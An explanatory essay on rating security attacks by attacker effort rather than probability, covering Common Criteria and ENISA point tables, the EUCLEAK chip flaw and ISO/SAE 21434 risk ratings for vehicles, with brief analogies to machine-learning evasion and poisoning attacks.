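# Rating attacks by effort instead of probability, and what such ratings can say about the robustness of machine learning

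## Why engineers rate an attacker's effort instead of the chance of attack

Engineers usually calculate risk by multiplying how likely a harmful event is by how much harm it would do, and organisations use the result to decide which dangers to deal with first. For a pump seal or a relay, the likelihood comes from failure records and bench tests. Engineers seldom have comparable data for a deliberate attack, so many security schemes instead score how much time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment the attack would take. Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, uses a score called attack potential, where a higher score means a harder attack. ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, uses a scale of attack feasibility that runs the other way, so "high" means an easy attack.

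Machine learning has the same gap. Laboratory tests can measure how often a doctored road sign fools an image classifier, but not how often people will doctor road signs.

### Why the likelihood is hard to give

An attacker who learns where a product is weak will attack it there, whereas a pump's weakest seal does not wear faster because someone has noticed that it is weak. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, pointed out that reliability engineers can in principle list every input a program might meet, but part of an attacker's job is to invent inputs that nobody listed. Attackers also drop a line of attack once it looks exhausted, so the mix of attacks never stabilizes.

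Records of breaches are also thin. Owners miss some breaches, and they often repair the flaws behind the ones they find, so last year's count describes the product before those repairs. The odds can also change suddenly. Common Criteria separates identification, which is devising an attack and showing once that it works, from exploitation, which is repeating it on another target. The first attacker has to do both, but once somebody publishes the method, a follower only has to do the exploitation, which may take an afternoon.

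The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks makers of medical devices to assess exploitability, meaning the ability to exploit the vulnerabilities present in a device or system, instead of the likelihood of a security incident. Its non-binding guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026), explains that security failures are hard to predict because they can be intentional as well as accidental. According to FDA, manufacturers therefore cannot quantify the likelihood of an incident from historical data or modelling. FDA contrasts this approach with ISO 14971, the standard for safety risks in medical devices, which normally uses probability, and recommends separate security and safety assessments.

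Before a device goes on sale, any rating of its exploitability is partly a guess. FDA therefore lets manufacturers either assume the worst case and add controls to match, or justify a milder rating for the device's whole life. It also expects ratings to go out of date, because a flaw that a penetration tester (someone hired to break in) managed to exploit will probably become easier for real attackers to exploit as the device ages. Manufacturers should design out any flaw that already appears in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

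FDA's argument supports the claim that a manufacturer filing for approval has no data a reviewer could use to check an estimate of the probability of an attack. It doesn't support FDA's stronger claim that such an estimate is "not possible", because forecasters routinely put numbers on deliberate human acts, and some of them are well calibrated.

European rules also describe attackers by their skills and resources, without specifying how many there are or how often they attack. ETSI's *Vulnerability Assessment extension for TVRA* (2025), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, adopts two assurance levels from the EU Cybersecurity Act. A product at the "substantial" level should minimise the risk from attackers with limited skills and resources, and a product at the "high" level should minimise the risk from attackers with significant skills and resources.

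### What goes into a rating

Common Criteria and ISO/SAE 21434 share five factors. In plain words, following Idrees, Roudier and Apvrille (2014), in *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint*, and Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, they are:

- Elapsed time: how long it takes to notice that a weakness may exist, work out a method and carry the attack through.
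- Expertise: the general skill the attack needs, for instance in cryptography or electronics.
- Knowledge of the target: what the attacker must know about this particular product, from public manuals up to design files that a handful of employees can open.
- Window of opportunity: how much access the attacker needs, and for how long. Some attacks need long access, which raises the risk of getting caught. Others need months of work elsewhere and a minute at the device.
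- Equipment: anything from an ordinary laptop to purpose-built tools.

Evaluators give points for each factor and add them up, so a short attack by an expert and a long one by a beginner can get similar totals. The factors don't include motive, although the Common Criteria definition that Idrees and colleagues quote mentions it. They address this omission with an assumption they treat as standard in security engineering, that someone will carry out any attack that is possible and brings even a small benefit. If someone is certain to try, evaluators only need to assess how difficult the attack is.

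An evasion attack alters an input at the time of use so that a model gets it wrong. For example, stickers on a stop sign can make a car's classifier read it as a speed limit sign. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. A poisoning attack tampers with the training data, as when someone adds mislabelled stop signs to a public image collection and a model trained on it later misreads real ones. The attack success rate is the share of attempts of one stated kind that succeed, such as 80 misread signs out of 100 with stickers. A robustness claim is a statement in an assurance argument about how a model behaves under attack and under what conditions, such as "in daylight, with stickers on up to a tenth of the sign, the classifier misreads at most 5 percent of stop signs".

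In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's internals, while in a black-box attack they can only observe its outputs. An attacker who can't see the internals can still use a transfer attack, which they build on a substitute model and which also works on the target. These distinctions mostly belong under two of the five factors, knowledge of the target and access to it. The attack success rate belongs under none of the five, because it is a conditional probability, the chance that an attack succeeds once someone has decided to try.

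### Effort in the place of operating time

Reliability engineers describe a system by how long it runs before it fails. Littlewood and colleagues, most of them reliability researchers, asked what should replace time when the failure is a security breach. Time works in reliability because it approximates load. It rarely does in security, since a badly protected system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. They proposed using the attacker's effort, which includes money, time, experience and ability. Effort also works as a measure when the system's running time is irrelevant. An attacker may study another copy of the system, or plant a Trojan horse in the system before it is switched on. A bribe's chance of success depends on its size and hardly at all on its duration.

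Let E be the effort needed for the next breach. Littlewood and colleagues define a security function R(e) = P(E > e), the probability that the system survives effort e. The attacker's chance of success at effort e is then S(e) = 1 − R(e).

An owner also wants to know about calendar years, and for that, they observed, one needs two random processes: breaches as a function of effort, and effort as a function of time. They studied only the former. The latter is hard to learn and depends on the surroundings, and resistance to a given effort seemed to them more naturally a property of the system itself. Joined together, the two processes give

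Expected successful attacks per year = λ ∫ S(e) dG(e)

Here λ is the number of attempts per year and G describes how effort is distributed over those attempts. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. If S(e) jumped from 0 to 1 at some threshold e\*, the formula would reduce to λ times the share of attempts that use at least e\* effort. An effort rating roughly locates e\*, the effort at which S(e) stops being negligible, but gives no information about λ or G.

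That omission can make a thousandfold difference. Suppose that under some rating, attempts with less than three months of expert work almost always fail, and half of the rest succeed. All four cases below get this rating. The figures are invented, except for the order of magnitude of the 800,000.

| Case | Attempts a year (λ) | Share with enough effort | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
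| Payment terminal in use worldwide | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 50 |
| Controller in a few waterworks | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 |
| Internet server, some determined attackers | 800,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 4 |
| Internet server, almost nothing but scripts | 800,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.004 |

The terminal and the controller differ in both λ and G, while the two servers differ only in the far tail of G. The servers' figure of 800,000 attempts a year comes from an old University of Maryland finding, reported in Dark Reading's *Study*, that attackers hit the average internet computer every 39 seconds. An owner who has counted the attempts may still be no closer to an answer, because nearly all of them are noise and the result depends on the rare serious ones.

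A "negligible" success rate can also produce many breaches if there are enough attempts. If trivial attempts on the server succeeded once in 100,000 tries, they would cause eight breaches a year, twice as many as the determined attackers in the third row. Holm and Sommestad (2017), in *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, measured S(e) near the bottom of the scale. They made 1,223 attempts with ready-made exploits, chosen from the results of automated vulnerability scans, and eight succeeded, about 0.65 percent. They concluded that attacks on servers were still too complicated for novices who cannot tune them. That seems fair for a single novice, but thousands of novices succeeding at that rate would cause many breaches. The average is still a poor guide to any one system, because all eight successes came from the same exploit module.

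### What the intrusion experiments found

Whether S(e) has a regular shape is an empirical question, and Littlewood and colleagues saw arguments on both sides. Attackers presumably try their best ideas first, which makes further effort less likely to produce a breach, but they also learn as they go, which makes it more likely. If these effects cancelled out, breaches would occur at a constant rate per unit of effort, and the effort between them would follow an exponential distribution, the simplest case in reliability theory. Littlewood and colleagues suggested testing this by having "tame" attackers try to breach a real system.

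A group at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg did this, at first together with Littlewood. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) describe the pilot in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*. The target was a set of 22 Sun workstations that shared one file server. Other people used the system daily, and it was configured as the vendor recommended. The researchers wanted 10 to 15 final-year computer engineering students with a strong interest in computers as attackers. The students had ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations but not the server. The researchers planted no weaknesses. The regular administrator kept up his usual, fairly light monitoring, while an experimenter checked that the students followed the rules and collected their reports of what they did.

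Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments of this kind to propose that an attack passes through three phases. Breaches are rare in the learning phase, considerably more likely in the standard attack phase, when the attacker works through known methods, and rare again in the innovative phase, when the attacker has to invent new ones. *Security intrusion process* (1997), a companion paper on an experiment in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system, attributes breaches in the learning phase mostly to luck. Jonsson and Olovsson found that breaches in the standard attack phase were statistically equivalent and that the times between them were exponentially distributed, which would let security engineers use the ordinary methods of reliability modelling.

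If the times between breaches in the standard phase are exponentially distributed, then after a slow start while the attacker learns, the chance of a breach rises gradually with effort, with no sudden jump at the rated threshold. With a mean time m between breaches, the chance of a breach within time t of the standard phase is 1 − exp(−t/m). An attacker who spends a tenth of m has a chance of about 10 percent, one who spends half of m about 39 percent, and one who spends all of it about 63 percent.

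The result may not generalize far. In the pilot, the researchers chose students of similar ability because they did not know how to include expertise in the effort variable. An exponential distribution of time therefore does not establish that effort in the full sense is exponentially distributed. The problem of combining five factors into one number remained unsolved, and current standards settle it by convention, using point tables. The experiments also could not provide evidence about λ or G, because the researchers had recruited the attackers themselves.

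Later modellers used the idea to compare systems, which is easier to defend than giving an absolute figure. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) estimates the expected time to compromise a component from its known, visible vulnerabilities and the attacker's skill level. The paper applies the model to an industrial control system before and after a set of security improvements. If the improvements leave the number of attempts unchanged, λ cancels out of the ratio, but G remains, so the result still depends on which skill levels one expects to face.

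### Whether to state a probability anyway

The argument for stating the chance of attack is that decisions about defences already depend on an estimate of it. Suppose a manufacturer can remove an attack for $100,000 a year, and each successful attack would cost $10 million. Buying the defence pays only if it prevents at least 0.01 successful attacks a year on average. A manufacturer who declines to buy it has in effect judged the figure to be lower. Writing the estimate down is better than leaving it unstated, because colleagues can then challenge it, compare it with the estimate behind last year's decision, and revise it when evidence comes in.

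Engineers who rate effort instead of probability still make assumptions about probability. Risk matrices have a row or column for likelihood, and engineers have to enter something there. Abouelnaga and Jakobs, in their summary of ISO/SAE 21434, say that risk combines impact with the "likelihood" of the attack path, and they use the feasibility rating as that likelihood. Ranking risks this way implicitly assumes that every attack draws the same number of attempts from the same mix of attackers. Engineers who instead assume that someone will carry out every rewarding attack are setting the probability of those attacks to 1.

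Littlewood and colleagues give a theoretical case for using probability to rate attacks. They treat probability as a degree of belief, which they consider no less scientific than a long-run frequency. An owner and an attacker know different things, so they can reasonably assign different probabilities to the same breach. If security testing showed that an owner's estimates were too optimistic, the owner could adjust later ones. Inventive attackers do not seem to them to rule out this approach, because an attack nobody imagined looks to the owner much like an odd natural input nobody anticipated.

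Defenders of effort ratings can accept most of this and still refuse to publish a probability. The decision to buy the defence implies only that the expected figure is above 0.01 a year, which is true of both 0.02 and 20. A published "3 percent" is far more specific, and once people have copied it into spreadsheets and multiplied it by other numbers, nobody can tell whether it came from data or from someone's judgement. A second laboratory can repeat an attack and dispute its effort score, but it can't run a similar test on a forecast of next year's attacks. On this view, a false number does more damage than a measure that is openly partial. Littlewood and colleagues did not give numbers themselves. They wrote that they were far from a theory that could assign quantitative measures to particular systems, and they advised starting with systems of modest security, where researchers might see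 enough breaches to learn from.

Refusing to state λ and G seems right when a manufacturer would have to state them for every customer, but it doesn't justify reading the rating as a likelihood. An owner can still use the rating in a spending decision without inventing a frequency, by calculating how often capable attempts must occur for the defence to pay for itself. In the example above, if half of all capable attempts succeed, that happens once there are more than 0.02 capable attempts a year, or one every fifty years. The operator of a payment network and the manager of a waterworks can each judge whether they expect more than that, provided they know from the effort rating what "capable" means.

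## Smart cards and chips under Common Criteria

Chips for bank cards, passports and laptops go through the strictest evaluations that Common Criteria offers, and evaluators use attack potential to decide which chips pass. The developer first writes a security target, a document that states what the product protects and how capable an attacker it must resist. The developer specifies that capability by choosing a level from 1 to 5 of AVA_VAN, the Common Criteria code for vulnerability analysis. An accredited laboratory then attacks the product. A certification body, usually a public authority such as BSI in Germany or ANSSI in France, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

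The laboratory follows Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). At levels 1 and 2, evaluators look for known weaknesses in sources such as security mailing lists. From level 3 they also read conference papers and university theses, and at levels 4 and 5 they work through the design documents according to a plan. They list the attacks that seem possible, estimate the effort each would take, and test those whose estimates need checking. One working attack with an effort score too low for the chosen level fails the product. If the flaw is a software bug, the developer usually fixes it and continues.

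### The point table

Evaluators add up points for the five factors:

| Factor | Points in the general table |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks and 4 for up to a month; each further month adds 3 points until the fourth (13 in all), then 2 until the sixth (17 in all); anything longer gets 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
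| Knowledge of the target | public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

If the window of opportunity is too short for the attack to work, evaluators treat the attack as impossible, regardless of its points for other factors.

Common Criteria describes these values as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators use values in between. Adding the values also treats unlike things as equivalent. Specialised equipment adds 4 points, the same as a month of work. An attack that takes a layman six months with ordinary tools and unlimited access gets 17 points, and so does one that an expert with bespoke equipment finishes within a month. These two attacks may not be equally hard, or equally serious threats to the same product.

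The total falls into one of five bands, and the lowest-scoring attack that works sets the highest level a product can claim. Some product types have their own point tables and bands, including smart cards and larger devices in protective casings, such as the tachographs that record truckers' driving hours. The values for the larger devices come from *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

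| Attack potential needed | General table | Smart cards | Security boxes | Highest AVA_VAN level the product can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0–9 | 0–15 | 0–13.5 | none |
| Enhanced-Basic | 10–13 | 16–20 | 14–15.5 | 2 |
| Moderate | 14–19 | 21–24 | 16–24.5 | 3 |
| High | 20–24 | 25–30 | 25–34.5 | 4 |
| Beyond High | 25 or more | 31 or more | 35 or more | 5 |

Scores from different columns can't be compared. If the easiest attack on a product scores 25 points, the product can claim level 5 under the general table but only level 4 as a smart card. ENISA also uses the band names differently. The names above describe the attacker who could carry out the attack, while ENISA's describe the attacker the product withstands, so a smart card that ENISA rates "Basic" belongs in the row called "Enhanced-Basic" here.

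### Why smart-card evaluators score the attack twice

Smart-card evaluators score identification and exploitation separately and add the scores, whereas the general table gives the whole attack one score. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) explains that people who rely on certificates need to know how much effort an attack takes once someone has published a script for it online. Evaluators therefore assume that a second attacker carries out the exploitation with complete step-by-step instructions from the first. ENISA calls this the worst case and notes that rival criminal groups may not share their methods.

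The document builds on version 3.2.1 of a paper in the Joint Interpretation Library, a collection of guidance from European certification bodies. A group representing the EU's national authorities endorsed it in March 2025, but the European Commission had not yet adopted it when ENISA published it. The points are:

| Factor | Points for identification / exploitation |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour 0/0, under a day 1/3, under a week 2/4, under a month 3/6, over a month 5/8, over four months 6/10 |
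| Expertise | layman 0/0, proficient 2/2, expert 5/4, experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0/0, restricted 2/2, sensitive 4/3, critical 6/5, known to a few individuals 9/not practical |
| Samples needed | under 10 0/0, under 30 1/2, under 100 2/4, over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | none 0/0, standard 1/2, specialised 3/4, bespoke 5/6, several kinds of bespoke 7/8 |
| Special test samples | public or not needed 0, restricted 2, sensitive 5, critical 9 (identification only) |

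The number of samples replaces the window of opportunity, because an attacker can buy cards and work on them at home for as long as they like. Evaluators rate equipment mainly by price, treating anything up to €10,000 as standard and anything above €200,000 as bespoke.

The last row covers chips that developers sometimes lend to laboratories, either with known secret keys or with protections that evaluators can switch off. These chips save time, but a real attacker would have to obtain one, so the evaluators add points for it. Some attacks require such a chip. For instance, an attacker who trains a neural network to read a key from a chip's power consumption first needs a chip whose key is known. Evaluators also have to consider whether the attacker could train on a similar product that anyone can buy. That would closely resemble a transfer attack in machine learning, with a substitute chip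 in place of a substitute model.

Time, samples and equipment receive more points in exploitation than in identification, presumably because each new attacker has to supply them again. But if every card contains the same master key and the first attacker extracts it, exploitation receives no points, because the instructions for later attackers will include the key.

Time also counts for less here than in the general table. It can add at most 16 points in total, which is barely enough for level 2. A layman with nothing but time therefore can't reach the score that a level 3 smart card has to withstand.

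### One attack, factor by factor

ENISA works through a hypothetical example in which an attacker fires a laser at a vulnerable chip to disturb its operation, for instance to bypass an authentication check.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 | 4 | Over a week but under a month at first, under a week for a follower |
| Expertise | 2 | 2 | Proficient knowledge of the function under attack |
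| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | Public information is enough |
| Samples needed | 0 | 0 | Fewer than ten, with little risk of destroying them |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 | An ordinary laser bench, which counts as specialised |
| Total | 8 | 10 | 18 |

With 18 points, this attack would limit the chip to level 2. The general table would give it about 11 points, which leads to the same level.

ENISA then rates the same chip in packages that are harder to open. If the chip sits under a second component, with resin filling the gaps, the attacker will probably ruin a few chips while opening the package. That adds 1 point for identification and 2 for exploitation, and the total of 21 is just enough for level 3. If the chip is glued to another one that it needs to work, the package adds 6 points, for a total of 24. The flaw in the chip is the same in all three cases. ENISA considers the methods for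 rating packages less mature than those for rating laser or side-channel attacks, so these extra points are among the less reliable ones.

Other parts of a score rest on judgement too. Evaluators often estimate the effort of an exploitation without carrying it out. They are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product, so if they rate an attack at more than four months, they have to extrapolate from measurements. They can't justify the rating by intuition or a lucky success. The developer can challenge the score before certification, and if the developer and the laboratory can't agree, the certification body decides.

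### What a certificate means

ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at level 5, and one to three for a product that builds on a certified chip. A level 5 certificate for a smart card therefore means roughly that, when it was issued, a competent laboratory that had spent a few person-months on testing knew of no working attack below 31 points. Attacks above 31 points may well exist, and the laboratory may know about them.

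Let A be the set of all attacks that would work on the product, and F the ones the laboratory found. Every attack in F is also in A, so

lowest score in A ≤ lowest score in F

The laboratory can report only the lowest score among the attacks it found, but a product's actual resistance depends on the lowest score among all possible attacks. If the individual scores are correct, an evaluation can therefore overstate the product's resistance but can't understate it. The size of the overstatement depends on which attacks the laboratory missed, and the laboratory can't know that.

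The certificate also gives no probability of attack. Common Criteria discusses estimating one from an attacker's motivation but rejects the idea, because motivation is hard to turn into a probability except at its extremes. The certificate doesn't give the chance that an attack succeeds either, even where evaluators could calculate it. In one worked example, users choose a PIN of at least four digits, and a lock on the terminal limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour. There are 5,026 permitted four-digit PINs, so guessing one takes about 42 hours on average. The attack scores 1 point because a beginner with ordinary equipment can do it within days. If people choose their PINs at random, an attacker who gives up after ten hours has a 12 percent chance of success, but the score doesn't use that figure.

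### EUCLEAK

The gap between F and A stayed open for more than 14 years in security chips from Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that the chips' cryptographic library had a side channel, a physical effect that reveals secret information, in this case the timing of a calculation. The attack works on YubiKey 5 devices, small keys that people plug into a computer to log in. Someone who has the device for a few minutes can copy the secret for one account and later log in as its owner, though they also need the password if the account asks for one. They have to open the plastic case, and then repackage the device to keep the owner from noticing.

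According to Roche, the chips and the vulnerable part of the library went through about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024, all at level 4 or 5. They also went through nearly 30 certificate maintenances, which are smaller reviews of changes to a certified product. The measuring equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. Roche also used an oscilloscope that cost about €30,000 more, but thinks the cheaper one would have been enough. The project took two years with long pauses, and at one point Roche thought he had given it up for good. Computing the secret from the measurements took 24 hours, but he expects further engineering could reduce this to less than one hour.

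A rough score, estimated from Roche's account with the smart-card table, looks like this:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5–6 | 3–4 |
| Expertise | 5–7 | 2–4 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 |
| Samples needed | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 |
| Special test samples | 0–2 | – |
| Total | 13–18 | 9–12 |

The last factor is included because Roche learned how the library worked by studying a cheap, publicly available smart card with a similar chip. ENISA gives 2 points for using such a substitute if it isn't publicly known that the substitute would work.

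The sum is 22 to 30 points, and a level 5 product has to withstand every attack rated below 31. On this estimate, the laboratories' mistake was missing the attack. If they had found it, the product would have failed, though a developer could have disputed the one-point margin at the top of the range.

That margin depends on the assumption that followers get complete instructions. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes an attempt by the security consultancy NCC Group to repeat the attack in two weeks, using Roche's publication and a home-made probe. The team captured the right signal but ran out of time before recovering a key. If exploitation takes an expert up to a month, it scores 14 points, and the total becomes 27 to 32. Repeating an attack from a published paper can therefore take more effort than running a script, and the worst-case assumption can change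 which level a product gets. That assumption still seems right for a certificate that has to hold for years, since somebody may write the script later.

The number of evaluations is weaker evidence than it seems, both for the chips' security before 2024 and against the laboratories afterwards. If each evaluation involved one to three person-months of testing, the total was between 7 and 20 person-years, probably more than Roche spent. But the laboratories had to spread that time over many kinds of attack. They also tested closely related products with similar methods, so the eightieth evaluation added little to what the first few had shown. ENISA tells laboratories not to repeat the evaluation of a certified chip when they assess a product built on it.

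EUCLEAK also can't show how often certified chips contain flaws like this one, because researchers seldom publish their failed attempts. Roche mentions a few other successful attacks on highly certified products, including his own team's 2021 attack on the chip in Google's Titan security key, which required about ten hours with the device. Another is ROCA (2017), by Nemec and colleagues, which factored widely used RSA moduli. An RSA modulus is part of a public key, and anyone who can factor it can calculate the private key without touching the chip.

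Roche still advises people to use their YubiKeys, because the keys protect against phishing and his attack needs physical access, expensive equipment and skill. This advice is sensible, but it relies on both the effort rating and a judgement that phishing is a much more common threat than someone borrowing the key and opening it.

### How ratings age

Certification bodies keep ratings up to date mainly by sharing what laboratories learn about attacks and by having products evaluated again.

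ENISA's document lists families of attacks that every laboratory has to consider, from lasers and side channels to malicious applications on the card. The public list only outlines these attacks, and the certification bodies hold more detailed descriptions and scored examples. Experts from manufacturers, laboratories and certification bodies compile the list and revise it as the state of the art changes. They also expect to revise the price guide for equipment, because tools get cheaper and computers get faster.

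The shared knowledge also lowers scores. The time and expertise that went into inventing a new type of attack count towards identification only until a date that the certification bodies agree on. Without those points, the estimate for EUCLEAK drops from 22–30 to 12–17. This would lower the highest level a vulnerable chip could reach from 3 or 4 to 2, or perhaps to no level at all. A buyer comparing two certificates therefore needs to look at their dates as well as their levels.

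Re-evaluation helps most against known attacks. When evaluators assess a product that combines certified components, Common Criteria requires them to search for weaknesses made public since the components were evaluated. They can skip older weaknesses unless something, such as a new technology, has made them much easier to exploit. This is a reasonable use of a limited budget, but it does little to uncover a flaw that nobody has described. One group of the affected Infineon chips received seven certificates between 2015 and 2024, and the flaw went undetected each time.

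Roche told Infineon, Yubico (which makes the YubiKey) and the German and French authorities about the flaw on 19 April 2024. Infineon had a tested patch by 26 July. Yubico, which was already replacing Infineon's library with its own, released firmware without the flaw on 6 May. YubiKey 5 devices with older firmware are still vulnerable.

### When an attack can be repeated at scale

EUCLEAK requires the attacker to get hold of each device. For many connected products, the greater worry is a remote attack that works on thousands of devices. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, argues that the smart-card method fits such products badly. He chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that develops standards for secure chips and software. He thinks evaluators use the method beyond its intended scope because there are few accepted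 alternatives.

Some of the criteria used to rate attacks on smart cards don't suit connected devices. The number of samples and the effort of opening a chip's package matter for laser attacks, but not for attacks over a network. Smart cards are hard to update, while connected devices often get regular patches, so an evaluated version may soon be out of date. Many smart cards also share secret keys, so exposing one key endangers every card that uses it. Newer devices tend to have their own keys, so breaking one does limited damage unless the attacker has found a way to repeat the attack on others with little effort.

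The smart-card score doesn't handle that last condition well. If identification takes effort I and each repetition takes effort X, then attacking n devices takes

I + nX

For a large n, the total effort depends almost entirely on X, but the score adds the points for I and X as if there were only one victim. The laser attack above scores 18, with 8 points for identification and 10 for exploitation. A hypothetical remote attack would also score 18 if several experts with specialised equipment needed more than four months to devise it (16 points) and a layman with a laptop could then repeat it in a minute (2 points). Attacking 10,000 devices with the laser, at three days each, would take one person 30,000 working days, which is more than a century. The remote attack would take about four working weeks once the experts had finished.

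Evaluators record the scores for identification and exploitation separately. A buyer of connected products should ask for the exploitation score and probably give it more weight than the total.

Another problem is that an attack that combines several flaws can score only slightly more points for identification than an attack that uses one. O'Donoghue gives the example of an attack on the protected area of a phone's processor, which exploited four vulnerabilities. Individually, each scores 6 to 8 points for identification. Under ENISA's rules, evaluators score the whole attack once, using the highest level of expertise and equipment that any step needs. If one expert with standard equipment took a few months to find all four flaws, identification would come to about 11 points. According to O'Donoghue, almost every known remote attack on such protected areas combines several vulnerabilities.

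His group is working on a rating method for software attacks, with levels that depend mainly on the attacker's time and expertise on the particular target. It lists AI agents as a new topic under the time needed to find a flaw. It is also asking whether a rating should account for conditions outside the attacker's control, such as whether the victim has to open a file. The slides describe this as a matter of attack probability. If the group includes it, the total will mix the effort an attack takes with the chance that it works, and users will find it harder to tell which one changed when a score goes up.

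## Road vehicles under ISO/SAE 21434

Car engineers took attack potential from Common Criteria, where a smart-card laboratory compares the score with a threshold to decide whether a product passes. A car manufacturer instead combines the score with the harm an attack would do to decide which attacks are worth preventing. UN Regulation No. 155 requires a risk assessment of this kind before a new type of vehicle can be approved. *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023) reports that the UN's guidance treats compliance with the standard as a good way to meet at least part of the regulation.

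### How effort became "attack probability"

The score entered car engineering through EVITA, a research project that the European Union co-funded from 2008 to 2011. Its partners, including BMW, Bosch, Continental and Infineon, wanted to design secure networks for the electronics inside a car. The project's risk analysis in *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios* (Ruddle, Ward and colleagues, 2009) uses the same five factors as Common Criteria and nearly the same points.

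Ruddle and colleagues noted that attack potential describes how difficult an attack is, whereas a risk calculation needs a probability. They therefore reversed the scale and called it "attack probability", with 5 for the easiest attacks and 1 for the hardest. They reasoned that more people can carry out an easy attack than a hard one. ISO/SAE 21434 later kept the reversed direction but renamed the quantity "attack feasibility" and reduced the five classes to four.

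| Points | Attack potential needed (Common Criteria) | EVITA "attack probability" | ISO/SAE 21434 attack feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | 5 | High |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 4 | High |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 3 | Medium |
| 20–24 | High | 2 | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 1 | Very low |

EVITA's classes aren't probabilities in the ordinary sense. Ruddle and colleagues made the usual assumption that someone will attempt every rewarding attack, and also assumed that an attacker with enough attack potential always succeeds. The number of capable attackers then affects only how often an attack happens, and EVITA had no data on that. In *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks*, a shorter paper from the same project, Henniger, Apvrille and colleagues describe the aim more modestly as ranking attacks by relative risk. Their estimates range from 8 points for relaying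 a real braking message to cars it doesn't concern, to 41 for installing malicious code in a chassis controller.

EVITA's rules for combining steps also fit effort better than probability. If either of two steps is enough for an attack, the attack gets the higher of their classes, because the attacker will choose the easier step. If the attacker needs both steps, the attack gets the lower class. This rule leaves out the extra work of doing both, much as the smart-card method does for attacks that combine several flaws.

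"Feasibility" is a better name, because it doesn't suggest that anyone has estimated a frequency.

### From a headlamp to a risk value

Dantas, Nigam and Ruess (2020), in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434*, follow an example from a draft of the standard, a headlamp that dips automatically when another car approaches. The analysis goes roughly like this:

1. Analysts identify an asset, here the messages that tell the lamp to switch on or off. The messages travel over the CAN bus, the shared wiring that connects a car's control units.
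2. They describe the damage if someone tampers with the asset. In this case the lamp could go out while the car is moving at night.
3. They describe the threat, which is an attacker sending forged lamp messages.
4. They rate the impact on road users as negligible, moderate, major or severe in each of four categories. Dantas and colleagues give the headlamp failure "major" for safety and for operation, and "negligible" for finances and privacy.
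5. They list attack paths. An attacker might get in through the navigation unit's Bluetooth or mobile connection, or through the connector that workshops use for diagnosis.
6. They rate the feasibility of each path. If several paths lead to the same threat, the standard suggests using the highest rating.
7. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, and then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

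The standard doesn't prescribe a method for step 6, but its Annex G gives three examples. One of them adds up points, which Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list as follows:

| Factor | Points in the Annex G example |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0, up to a week 1, up to a month 4, up to six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
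| Knowledge of the target | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Suppose a proficient attacker (3) could forge the lamp messages through the diagnostic connector after a week's work (1), using restricted information (3), moderate access (4) and a laptop (0). The total is 11, so feasibility is high.

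The standard's example risk matrix then gives the risk value. For major impact, the value runs from 1 at very low feasibility to 4 at high feasibility, so the headlamp attack gets a 4. Severe impact gets 2 at very low feasibility, 3 at low and 5 at high. Negligible impact gets 1 even at high feasibility. In Breier and Hou's experience, organisations commonly act on risks of 3 or more.

The "high" band is so wide that a manufacturer can make an attack much harder without changing its rating. If a layman could forge the messages in an afternoon from public instructions, the attack would score 0, which is also "high" and also gives a risk value of 4. Closing that route and leaving only the 11-point one would not change the risk value. Under Common Criteria's general table, the same improvement would take a product from failing every level to qualifying for level 2. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting,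 who assess companies against the standard, also remark on the length of this "plateau" in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*. The band covers 14 possible scores, compared with six for "medium" and five for "low".

### The jump after one month

For elapsed time, ISO/SAE 21434 assigns 4 points to an attack that takes up to a month and 17 to one that takes up to six months, with no step in between. An attack that takes five weeks therefore gets the same points as one that takes half a year. Common Criteria's general table rises in monthly steps between those two values, and EVITA had one intermediate step of 10 points for up to three months.

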